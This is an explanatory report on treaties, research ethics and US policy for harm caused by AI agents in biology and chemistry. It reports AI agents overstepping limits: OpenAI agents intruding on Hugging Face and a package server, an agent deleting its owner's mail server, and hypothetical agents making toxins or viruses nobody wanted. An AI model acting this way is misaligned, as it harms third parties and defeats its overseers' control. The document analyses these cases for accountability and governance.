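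Two studies from 2025 give better evidence. King and colleagues, at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, used AI models trained on DNA to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. In a Microsoft-led project, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to change the sequences of proteins of concern while keeping their predicted structures much the same. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot dangerous requests, and some of that software missed many of the redesigned proteins. Updates fixed most of the problem, but not all. The team worked entirely on computers, so the study doesn't show that the redesigned proteins would function.

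Neither the biological nor the chemical weapons treaty excludes a substance because software designed it. The biological treaty covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and its members agreed in 1986 that it also covers artificially created agents. The chemical treaty has almost the same wording about origin. Both treaties' definitions apply whether or not anyone has seen the substance before, whereas schedules of chemicals and software that compares orders with known sequences can miss new substances.

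A newly designed protein that poisons people would probably fall under both the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Synthetic toxins are close to chemical weapons, according to the United Nations legal library, and both treaties cover toxins, which prevents a loophole between them, according to The Trench. A designed virus would fall under only the biological weapons treaty.

### Justification and intention

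Article I of the biological treaty, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, commits each state never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease. The article also covers equipment designed to use those agents for hostile purposes.

Article II(1)(a) of the chemical treaty, by contrast, treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The type and quantity of the chemical must also be consistent with the permitted purpose.

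| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Substances it can cover | Any biological agent or toxin | Any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals |
| What keeps a substance outside the ban | A peaceful justification for that type and quantity | An intention to use it for a permitted purpose, if the type and quantity fit |
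| Does it matter who or what designed it? | No | No |
| Separate list for inspections | None | Three schedules |

Under the biological weapons treaty, an outsider can often judge whether there is a justification for holding an agent from the type and quantity stored. The chemical weapons treaty also depends on intention, which somebody must hold, but it doesn't say who.

### A substance that nobody wanted

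Suppose a machine makes a toxic chemical and no person has any purpose for it. Read literally, the chemical treaty makes that chemical a weapon, because it treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless somebody intends them for a permitted purpose. A lack of intention therefore makes the chemical unlawful, whereas under computer-crime law it helps the defendant.

The other reading is that a weapons treaty applies only where someone has a plan, or at least a hostile programme. Otherwise a cleaner who produced toxic gas by mixing bleach with the wrong product would have made a chemical weapon, which is absurd.

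The treaty's definition of a weapons factory gives some support to this second reading. It excludes a plant where a dangerous chemical forms as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, as long as the chemical is no more than 3% of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. The drafters therefore foresaw toxic chemicals that nobody wanted, and accepted small amounts under supervision. A defender of the literal reading could reply that the drafters needed the exception only because the definition would otherwise have covered the plant. But the second reading seems better for small amounts that arise during ordinary work, since somebody intends the work as a whole.

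"Justification" in the biological treaty is ambiguous too. It could mean a reason somebody actually has, in which case an unwanted strain has none and the treaty bans it. It could also mean a reason somebody could give, in which case a few vials might be acceptable because a laboratory could use them to test a vaccine. Fifty litres would be very hard to justify in either sense.

In practice, undirected harm usually involves an innocent human purpose, as it did at the vaccine company, rather than no purpose at all. The difference in wording between the two treaties matters most in such cases. If the company's AI agent had made a toxic chemical, the managers could truthfully say that they intended everything in the building for medical research. That would meet the first condition of the chemical treaty's exception, even for a substance they would have destroyed if they had found it, leaving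 only the test of type and quantity. The managers' good intentions carry less weight under the biological treaty, because the strain itself needs a justification.

The managers might still be able to give a justification. Researchers sometimes need a more dangerous strain to learn why a vaccine fails, and the AI agent made this one for that reason. The treaty text alone therefore can't settle the case of the incubator sale. The answer would also depend on whether the same work could have been done with a safer strain, how much the agent planned to grow, and which sense of "justification" a court adopted.

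### From treaties to crimes

Both treaties bind states, so a prosecutor needs a national law to charge a person or a company. Article IV of the biological treaty requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Only the chemical treaty expressly requires states to pass criminal laws, according to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, which explains a treaty proposed by the academic Harvard Sussex Program. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 separately requires every state to have laws that bar non-state actors from making or acquiring biological or chemical weapons.

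The programme's *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* would have made individuals criminally liable across borders. Governments never adopted it, but it shows how experts have thought about responsibility. Its preamble describes any development or production of these weapons as "the result of the decisions and actions of individual persons". Its offences apply to any person who acts "knowingly". A person is a human being or, where national law allows, a legal entity such as a company. Anyone who reasonably believed the conduct was lawful would have a defence.

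India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000, reproduced by Indian Kanoon) copies the treaty's exception for chemicals "intended" for permitted purposes. American law punishes people who knowingly develop or produce biological agents for use as a weapon. It also has a lesser offence of knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The lesser offence fits undirected harm better because prosecutors don't have to show that anyone wanted a weapon, though they still have to show that someone knew the agent was there.

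### A person asks for a weapon

The easiest case is a user who tells an AI agent to design a poison for use against people and arrange for somebody to make it. The user is developing a chemical weapon, just as if they had hired a chemist, even if they couldn't have drawn the molecule or had never heard of the design the agent chose.

It is harder to say when the development begins. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* cites an older legal guide by Krutzsch and Trapp, which defines development as "the preparation of the production of chemical weapons" and separates it from research, which the treaty permits. It also cites Nicholas Sims, who doubted that this distinction makes technological sense but thought that treaty negotiation required it. Asking a chatbot a single question would probably not count as development, but ordering materials for the chosen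 design would. Some national laws would punish the attempt before that point.

The company that supplied the AI agent would not normally be guilty, because it didn't know about the plan. Suppliers who do know can be convicted. A Dutch court found the trader Frans van Anraat guilty of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with chemicals that he knew it would use to make chemical weapons.

### A toxic candidate stays on file

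Suppose a pharmaceutical company asks an AI agent to improve a heart drug. One of the agent's designs scores very well on the measures the company chose but would probably be lethal in tiny doses. The agent saves it with several hundred others, and nobody opens the file.

A company whose AI designs a toxic chemical while searching for a heart drug probably doesn't violate the treaty. A file isn't a toxic chemical, and the ban on keeping weapons doesn't cover information about them. Designing drug candidates is research, and nobody is preparing to produce a weapon. Urbina and colleagues generated thousands of such designs on purpose, and their exercise was still compatible with the treaty because they wanted to warn people about the danger and made none of the chemicals. A company that generates one design by accident has a stronger case that it complied.

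The AI agent isn't legally a developer either. Its task was to improve a drug, and even an agent trying to cause harm would not be a "person" under the Harvard Sussex definition. If an employee later finds the file and starts making the compound as a poison, that employee becomes the developer. Until then, the company has a security problem that the treaties do little to address.

### A laboratory makes it before anyone looks

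Now suppose the company has connected the AI agent to a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Overnight, the laboratory makes 20 milligrams of the lethal candidate, and nobody looks at the results until morning.

The chemical treaty defines "production" as the formation of a chemical "through chemical reaction", without mentioning a producer. This definition applies only to the article on declarations and inspections of industry, not to the main ban. Still, the company would struggle to argue that nobody had produced the chemical, since it owns the laboratory and set the task. Its better argument is that the chemical isn't a weapon, because the company intended the laboratory's work for medicine and 20 milligrams is a normal amount for research.

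That argument gets weaker once a chemist reads the results, because both treaties ban keeping a weapon as well as making one. The company then knows what is in the vial and needs a permitted reason to keep it, such as research on an antidote. Without one, it should destroy the contents. A manager who keeps the vial in the hope of selling it as a poison commits an intentional crime, however the substance was made. Telling staff not to read the results wouldn't protect the company, since that would be wilful blindness.

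The AI agent could also misunderstand a production target and make much more of the chemical, say 40 kilograms. That is too much for heart research, so the chemical treaty's exception would fail regardless of what the company intended. Read literally, the treaty would then class the chemical as a weapon. Yet nobody would be guilty under a criminal law that requires knowledge, at least until an employee discovered the chemical. The treaty's definition of a weapons factory wouldn't apply either, because it excludes plants with a production capacity below one tonne for the relevant chemicals.

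If this accident involved a biological agent, the state's own duty under Article IV would also apply. The duty to "prevent" is not limited to deliberate production, so a government that let automated laboratories grow dangerous agents unsupervised might break the treaty even if none of its citizens had committed a crime. But the article lets each state decide which measures are necessary and contains nothing specific about laboratories.

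### What the treaty bodies are doing

The OPCW's AI group had 15 members, worked through 2025 and made 16 recommendations. It considered AI agents as well as simpler design tools. It warned that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment gives only a partial picture when a user designs a molecule on a computer and a distant laboratory makes it. The group cites a study by the RAND research institute that identified 15 organisations that run laboratories for remote customers.

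The group uses "misuse" more broadly than most writers do. It includes unintentional cases, which it attributes to mistakes, lack of awareness, insufficient expertise and overreliance on automated outputs. This definition comes closer to covering undirected harm than most of the older rules do, but every cause it lists is a failing by a human user. An AI agent could produce the lethal heart-drug candidate even for a user who was experienced, careful and fully aware of the treaty.

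The warning signs the group proposes have a similar limit. They include making toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", unusual queries on chemical-design platforms, anonymous access for sensitive work and rapid prototyping of new ingredients. The heart-drug company has a legitimate context, uses its own name and is supposed to try new compounds quickly. Unusual queries might attract attention, but only if somebody was checking the AI agent's actions as well as its user's identity. The group recommends that the OPCW study how remote and automated laboratories reduce reliance on human expertise, which could lead to better warning signs. It accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI.

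Progress on biological weapons has been slower. In September 1994, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen it (Dando and Whitby, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, 2025). The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that would have set up an inspection body. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded member states that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

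Guterres was addressing a working group that has been discussing both gaps since 2023. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that the group had 15 meeting days a year and had to decide everything by consensus. Member states had urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including how often it would report, but still disagreed about controls on transfers of biological materials and know-how. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027.

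In February 2024 IAP, a network of science academies, held a trial run of a scientific advisory panel for the treaty, with AI as its subject. The 38 experts from 32 countries who met in Trieste called for continuous review of AI trends. A standing panel could tell governments when automated biology laboratories were becoming common and suggest what Article IV should require of them.

If an AI agent at a vaccine company grew a strain that nobody could justify, the Biological Weapons Convention would give no international body the right to inspect the company. Other countries would probably learn of the strain only if the company told its government and the government told them.

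## Does the dual-use dilemma in research ethics depend on a third-party wrongdoer?

Most research that could help somebody make a weapon is legal, so scientists often have to decide for themselves whether to do it and whether to publish the results. Ethicists call the hard cases dual-use dilemmas. In Miller and Selgelid's 2007 account, a well-meaning researcher produces something that could do a lot of good but that other people could use to do great harm. They wrote that this is a dilemma for the researcher "because of the potential actions of others". Governments that fund or restrict the research face the dilemma too.

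Miller later made a third-party wrongdoer part of the definition of dual use. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), Miller says that the Chernobyl disaster is not a dual-use case, however negligent the operators were, because "there is no secondary evil user". By the same definition, undirected harm by an AI agent isn't a dual-use case either. But the definition doesn't settle whether the researcher's duties are any different when there is no wrongdoer, because that depends on why the wrongdoer matters.

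### The mousepox and bird flu papers

In the two standard cases, people feared a wrongdoer but none has appeared. In one of them, the Australian mousepox experiment, critics objected that the scientists might be helping terrorists by publishing their results in 2001.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the Australian government decided publication was safer, partly because a printed warning would help to prevent an accident. Officials worried that another group with no terrorist aims might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be.

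*Dual-use decision making* (Evans, 2015) describes the second case, a pair of studies on H5N1 bird flu that became public in 2011. Wild H5N1 infects people only through birds, but it kills about 59% of people known to have caught it. Two teams modified the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. An American advisory board on biosecurity first recommended that the journals leave out key details, then changed its mind in 2012 after the scientists revised their papers. Meanwhile, researchers in the field agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

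Supporters of the bird flu work said it would help with vaccines and spotting the next pandemic. Evans doubts both claims, partly because the same genetic change can have different effects in different flu strains. When discussing the harms, Evans mentions "intentional or accidental release" together, as though the difference mattered little. The difference is irrelevant if only the size and likelihood of the harm matter.

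### Why another person's choice might matter

Many people nevertheless feel that it does make a difference. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The research does no harm by itself. Harm follows only if somebody else later makes a free choice to misuse it.
2. That choice moves some or all of the responsibility from the researcher to the wrongdoer.
3. The researcher therefore has to consider only the wrongdoing that they can foresee, and may weigh it, at a discount, against the benefits.

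The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which has support in both ethics and law. Miller accepts that researchers may have diminished responsibility if someone else directly causes the harm, and may have none if the harm is unlikely, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices. The law has a similar doctrine called *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new intervening act". In the classic statement by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the second person's act must be free, deliberate and informed, and the two people must not be working together. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer stabs a neighbour with it, the stabbing is the customer's doing, not the shop's.

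The size of the discount can decide whether a project should go ahead. In another chapter of the 2013 volume, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a flu project with a 50% chance of producing a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss of 5,000 lives exceeds the expected benefit of 2,500, so the scientist should drop the project. Douglas points out that someone who cares about more than outcomes could weight these figures differently. If the scientist gives the terrorist's victims less than half weight because the terrorist is the one who kills them, the project becomes acceptable.

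### Objections to the discount

In the volume's chapter on double effect, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke argues that people often have to answer for what others do. Double effect is the doctrine that it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend, if the good is important enough. Uniacke finds that dual-use cases fit the doctrine only loosely, but she draws a useful test from it: a person is responsible for someone else's harmful act if they can reasonably foresee it and they provide the means or the opportunity. One example is a bartender who, however careful, will almost certainly serve somebody who then drives drunk. The bartender has to consider that risk, be able to justify taking it, and try to prevent the harm, but being responsible in this sense doesn't make the bartender as guilty as the driver.

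The philosopher of science John Forge takes a stricter view in his chapter. He rejects the idea that people are responsible only for what they intend, and compares scientists to railway guards. If a carriage door is open when the train leaves, the guard is to blame rather than the passengers, because checking the doors is the guard's job. Forge thinks scientists have a similar duty because their work affects everyone. He says they should justify a project as if the bad use were its main purpose and the good use merely a reason not to abandon it, which leaves very little room to discount the bad use.

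Complicity also matters. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, observes that most of us would expect an arms manufacturer to consider what its customers will do with the weapons. The manufacturer doesn't intend misuse and isn't directly responsible for it, but this weakens its duty to do so only somewhat. Douglas adds that scientists may have a reason not to join a group that wrongly makes misuse possible, even if their own contribution makes no difference.

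Miller goes further and proposes a separate duty, the "no means to harm" principle, which forbids foreseeably providing others with the means to intentionally do great harm. The principle has exceptions, such as giving guns to the police.

A further difficulty is that the benefits usually depend on other people's choices too. Evans notes that before bird flu research could protect anyone, companies would have to develop and make a vaccine, regulators would have to approve it, and nurses would have to give it to people. A lone attacker might need nobody's help. If the free choices of others reduce the researcher's blame for an attack, they should presumably also reduce the credit for a vaccine, so the discount would apply to benefits as well as harms. Someone could reply that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but that argument leads towards Forge's position and away from the discount.

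Even in law, the basis for giving intervening human choices a special status is weak. The criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish thought the idea was deeply ingrained in how people assign blame, but found its origin somewhat mysterious.

These objections justify discounting a researcher's responsibility less than many scientists would like, though perhaps not removing the discount entirely. A terrorist still seems more to blame for an attack than a scientist whose paper the terrorist read.

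### Replacing the terrorist with an AI agent

Suppose a virologist publishes a study of how a flu virus might become more dangerous to people. In one case, a terrorist reads it, makes the virus and releases it. In another, a drug company asks an AI agent connected to an automated laboratory for a better vaccine. The agent finds the study and makes the virus to test its vaccines against, and a technician who doesn't know what is in the dish catches it. Nobody at the company asked for the virus or would have allowed it.

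The first premise now looks doubtful. The harm still depends on a later step that the virologist didn't take, but that step may not have been anybody's free choice. Hart and Honoré's rule requires an act by a second person, and the law doesn't treat software as a person. The ethical question is less settled, because some of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face after noting that it was out of bounds, which at least resembles a deliberate and informed choice.

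In a footnote to the chapter, Uniacke imagines a driver whose brakes have failed and who swerves away from a group of children. The car hits a pedestrian only because somebody jostles the pedestrian into its path. We might regard the jostling as a primary cause if it was malicious or negligent, but as part of the circumstances if it just resulted from a crowded pavement. If an AI agent can be neither malicious nor negligent, its actions are part of the circumstances, like jostling on a crowded pavement.

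The second premise requires someone else to take over the responsibility. In the vaccine story, that could be the company, which chose to connect the AI agent to the laboratory. If it did so carelessly, it is a secondary user who is negligent rather than malicious. Uniacke's account of dual use covers "malicious or negligent use", so on that account the virologist still faces a dual-use dilemma and can still claim some reduction in responsibility, even though no one intended the harm.

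The company's position changes far more. A firm whose product falls into a terrorist's hands can blame the terrorist, but the only thing between this company and the harm is its own AI agent. OpenAI was in the same position over Hugging Face. What happens to the discount therefore mainly concerns whoever develops or runs the AI agent.

### Does the operator answer as if for an escaped pathogen?

One possibility is that the discount disappears. A laboratory that lets a virus escape is responsible for its locks, its training and its decision to keep the virus at all, and it shares none of that responsibility with the virus. If an AI agent bears no responsibility either, its operator is in the same position. In Douglas's example, a 5% chance that an AI agent will cause 100,000 deaths would then count in full, and the project would fail.

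A scientist who gives a terrorist's victims less than half the weight of accident victims could accept a 5% risk of mass murder but not a 5% risk of an equally deadly accident, even though the scientist would have made both possible. I think this odd result is a reason to doubt large discounts in general, not a reason to be more lenient with AI agents.

The comparison with a pathogen is imperfect because a virus in a given laboratory has only a few ways out, whereas an AI agent can find a route its operator never thought of. The operator may say that nobody could have foreseen it, but Forge also holds scientists responsible for what they should have foreseen, which doesn't require predicting the exact route. When OpenAI resumed its tests after the takeover of its package server, its staff had good reason to expect more trespassing, though no reason to think of Hugging Face in particular.

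### Or does nobody answer?

The other possibility is that no one is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument that it is hard to hold manufacturers responsible for behaviour they didn't want, because they don't fully control what a learning machine does. Society then has to choose between banning the machine and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of its actions.

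Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a decision they didn't control, and pointless to blame a machine that can't suffer punishment. Since a just war requires that somebody be answerable for the killing, Sparrow treated this gap in responsibility as a reason for armies not to use these weapons, rather than as an excuse for whoever deployed them.

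Some descriptions of the gap show only that no *single* person is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an AI agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The owner, the person who made the request and the designers might well share responsibility for that. But people who share responsibility can each still bear a great deal of it. In Miller's example, five men each stab a sixth man once. No single wound is necessary or sufficient for his death, yet each of the five is fully responsible for it.

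Responsibility gaps also occur in human groups. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a theorem by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options on several criteria, such as a committee choosing between job candidates. If the group's procedure never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility, it must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the outcome. Few people would conclude that committees should be freed of all accountability or replaced by dictators.

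The most direct reply is that people choose to act without control. Matthias's alternatives include not using the machine, so someone who uses it anyway has made a decision and can answer for it. This reply covers most of the 2026 intrusions. It works less well for an operator who took every reasonable precaution, and hardly at all for a concern that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises, an AI agent that keeps running with no identifiable owner. That case does leave a responsibility gap, although someone presumably started the agent.

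Ordinary people seem reluctant to leave a gap in responsibility. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI system both intended a harm, participants thought the human had done more to cause it, even when the human was further back in the chain. This is evidence about misuse more than undirected harm, and it shows what people feel rather than what is fair. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the same instinct as a danger, since people may look for a human scapegoat when no particular human's decision led to the harm.

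### Control without blame

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders suggested in 2004 that the debate conflates accountability with responsibility. In their terms, an artificial agent can be *accountable*, meaning that it is the source of a morally good or bad action, without being *responsible*, meaning that it deserves praise or blame. People can then control the agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Dog owners do something similar when they muzzle a dog that bites, even though they don't think it deserves blame.

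This fits how the companies dealt with the intrusions, since they did not have to establish who was to blame before acting. Hugging Face locked the AI agents out before it knew whose they were, and OpenAI later stopped all use of its research model.

But restraining an AI agent doesn't compensate anyone, and it gives the company no reason to be more careful next time unless the shutdown is expensive. A company might also delete a faulty model and present that as the end of the matter. Floridi and Sanders's distinction is useful for deciding what to do with the AI agent, but the people who built and ran it can still deserve blame for their own decisions.

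### What is left of the dilemma

Weighing benefits against foreseeable harm doesn't require a wrongdoer. Miller and Selgelid estimate the danger of a project by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be, and this calculation applies equally to an AI agent and a terrorist. So do Forge's demand for a justification and the search for a safer way to get the same benefit. Hähnel, in *Conceptualizing dual use*, asks whether dual use is a property of technologies, a problem for research ethics or a precondition for trade-offs. If it is a precondition for trade-offs, a wrongdoer is not essential to it.

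The evidence used to estimate risk does change. To estimate the risk from terrorists, Miller and Selgelid would look at their ability, opportunity and motivation. For an AI agent, assessors would replace evidence about motivation with evidence about behaviour, such as how often the agent has overstepped in tests and what equipment it can reach.

The discount doesn't apply, at least to the person or company that runs the AI agent. Miller's "no means to harm" principle, as worded, doesn't apply either, because it covers only harm that others do intentionally. A developer that gives an AI agent access to a laboratory hasn't provided a malevolent person with anything. Miller could extend the principle to harm that nobody intends, but it would then be close to an ordinary duty of care and would also cover Chernobyl.

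Advice about publication can also reverse depending on where the main danger lies. There is a case for keeping a result like the mousepox one secret if the main danger is a terrorist, but the Australian officials' reasoning favours publishing a warning if it is a laboratory that stumbles on the same result. An AI agent complicates this further, because the paper that warns its operator could also give the agent the idea. A warning that names the danger but omits the method might alert people while limiting the risk of misuse, and the American board first proposed roughly this for the bird flu papers.

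## Who is accountable when an AI agent designs and runs an experiment?

Under American research policy, the principal investigator, the scientist who holds the grant and runs the project, is accountable for an experiment. Universities and funding agencies rely on the investigator's account of the work when they review it, because nobody else knows the plan as well. An AI agent can undermine this arrangement by changing the plan without the investigator's knowledge.

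### From a list of pathogens to a forecast of results

In 2012, the year after the bird flu studies became public, the US government told its agencies to look for dual-use projects in the research they funded. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar job. Reviewers looked at work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it aimed at, or could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce, one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily or a vaccine stop working.

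A replacement policy issued in May 2024 kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated". According to COGR, an association of research universities, it vastly expanded the number of pathogens, toxins and types of experiment that needed review. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order also stopped federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. According to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, then ended support for such work by foreign groups in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspended support for the rest.

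The rule now in force is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts and resistance to a vaccine. The ban applies to work with any biological agent, rather than to a list of pathogens. Work that only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes can still receive federal funding after an outside review.

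The policy no longer uses the phrase "reasonably anticipated". The nearest equivalent is its definition of "has the potential", which covers outcomes that scientists in the relevant field "would expect" with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not those they would think technically possible but highly unlikely. This is an objective standard, like negligence. However, the policy doesn't define "substantial risk" or "could potentially", the phrases that separate banned work from work that needs review. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

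An application for federal money goes through four steps:

1. The investigator decides whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the investigator and a university committee with at least five life-science experts analyse the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If the agency is considering the project for funding, it sends a fuller assessment and a safety plan to an independent national body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days.
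4. The agency decides, and any money comes with the safety plan as a condition.

The investigator has to keep evaluating the work after it starts. If it may meet the definition of banned research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. "Failure to recognize and report unanticipated" research of this kind can cost both the investigator and the university their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

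This policy therefore deals better with harm that no human intended than computer-crime law does. It covers any experiment that "achieves" a banned outcome, even if no human sought that outcome, and the penalty for failing to recognise such an experiment applies without bad intent. But the policy still depends on somebody noticing that an experiment has become one it covers.

Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees, and the projects flagged under the 2025 order remain paused until NIH has its own requirements in place, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

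### What AI systems do at the bench

In 2023 a system called Coscientist linked GPT-4 to literature searches, computer code and laboratory equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts it among the demonstrations that language models could automate parts of the process from designing an experiment to analysing its results.

A later project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks was much larger. Ginkgo runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments that customers send in as software instructions. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make a glowing green protein in a mixture of cell extracts, without living cells. It designed experiments for plates of 384 tiny wells, software checked that the robots could carry them out, and the robots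 mixed the ingredients and measured the glow. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

Six rounds over six months covered 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous published record of $698, and gave a 27% higher yield. GPT-5 did not produce these gains alone. Before the fourth round, staff improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave the model internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but the study didn't separate the effects of these changes.

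People also chose the goal, wrote all the robots' protocols, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. GPT-5 decided what went into the wells. In *LabApprentice* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and worked at the bench. A system that both designed the experiments and programmed the equipment would need few human decisions once it had a goal. AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory, may be close to that. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that the laboratory coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 experimental steps.

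Projects in which an AI agent designs and runs experiments are still unusual. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Google built a similar system in 2026, and its staff still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots, according to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*.

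### A signature that comes before the plan

An investigator signs the statement before the work begins, but an AI agent is useful because it can revise the work as results come in. At the start of the Ginkgo project, nobody could have told a reviewer what the recipes in the last round would contain. This didn't matter, because the mixtures contained no living organism and the worst likely result was a plate that didn't glow. If an investigator gave an AI agent the same freedom with a live virus, they would be signing the statement before anyone knew which experiments it would cover.

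The 2026 policy applies to computer-designed organisms when a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous one. It exempts purely computational research, except work involving foreign entities of concern. It doesn't discuss organisms that an AI agent designs and makes after the agency has approved the proposal.

Fewer human decisions also mean fewer chances to catch a change of direction. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) ranks scientific AI agents by the largest loop they can complete without a mandatory human decision. At its third level, an AI agent designs and carries out a physical experiment and responds to the results, and ordinary operation requires no human approval. Under this ranking, a laboratory becomes more autonomous by removing the human decisions that an investigator would examine.

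The investigator may not be able to read everything either. In the last three rounds of the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 and the robots tested about 250 recipes a day. GPT-5 kept a laboratory notebook, but it wrote so many entries, with so many suggestions for new ingredients, that the team asked it to rank the suggestions. In the early rounds, another language model reviewed the designs in the role of principal investigator. The best recipes came from designs it had scored low as well as high, so there is little sign that its reviews helped.

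Even a person who notices a problem may let it pass. GPT-5 once put so many ingredients into a recipe that it specified a negative amount of water. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that Ginkgo's technicians saw this and ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues describe what seems to be the same plate as a flaw the team discovered only afterwards. The mistake was harmless, and running the plate may have been sensible, but the technicians were thinking about whether the robots could run it.

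The reporting requirements have a smaller gap. An investigator must tell the agency when the project's "key personnel" change, and the policy defines these as individuals who contribute substantively to the science. That definition would cover a new postdoctoral researcher but apparently not a new AI model that designs every experiment.

### What suppliers can see

Laboratories usually order new DNA from an outside company, which checks whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these checks to the alarm that followed the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002.

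A White House policy of 5 November 2026 makes the rules for screening DNA orders stricter for federally funded buyers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says approved suppliers will have to put orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through government-verified screening, check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIH grant holders must buy their DNA from such suppliers by July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, and the older rules apply until then. An *Open Letter* from scientists and former officials, published by GEN (2026), had called for mandatory screening in June.

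None of these checks compares an order with the project's approved plan. If an AI agent at a university orders part of a virus that the university is known to study, the customer is genuine and a flagged sequence has an innocent explanation. Wittmann and colleagues showed with redesigned proteins that the screening software can also miss a new design altogether. An AI agent that only changes material already in the freezer may not need to order anything.

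Cloud laboratories have more information, because customers send them the instructions for the experiment itself. Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, at prices from $39 a run. The automatic checks in the GPT-5 project confirmed that a design was complete and that the robots could carry it out, but they weren't meant to detect dangerous experiments. The 2026 research policy doesn't set separate duties for laboratories that run other people's experiments. A laboratory that checked its customers' identities would learn little about an honest university's AI agent.

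### One night in a vaccine project

Laboratories already run experiments around the clock, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. Suppose a virologist has an NIH grant to find the weak points of a vaccine against a respiratory virus that spreads between people. The virologist plans to test patients' blood samples against 40 strains from the freezer, and confirms in writing that the project isn't potential gain-of-function research. NIH agrees. An AI agent then runs the tests on the university's robots.

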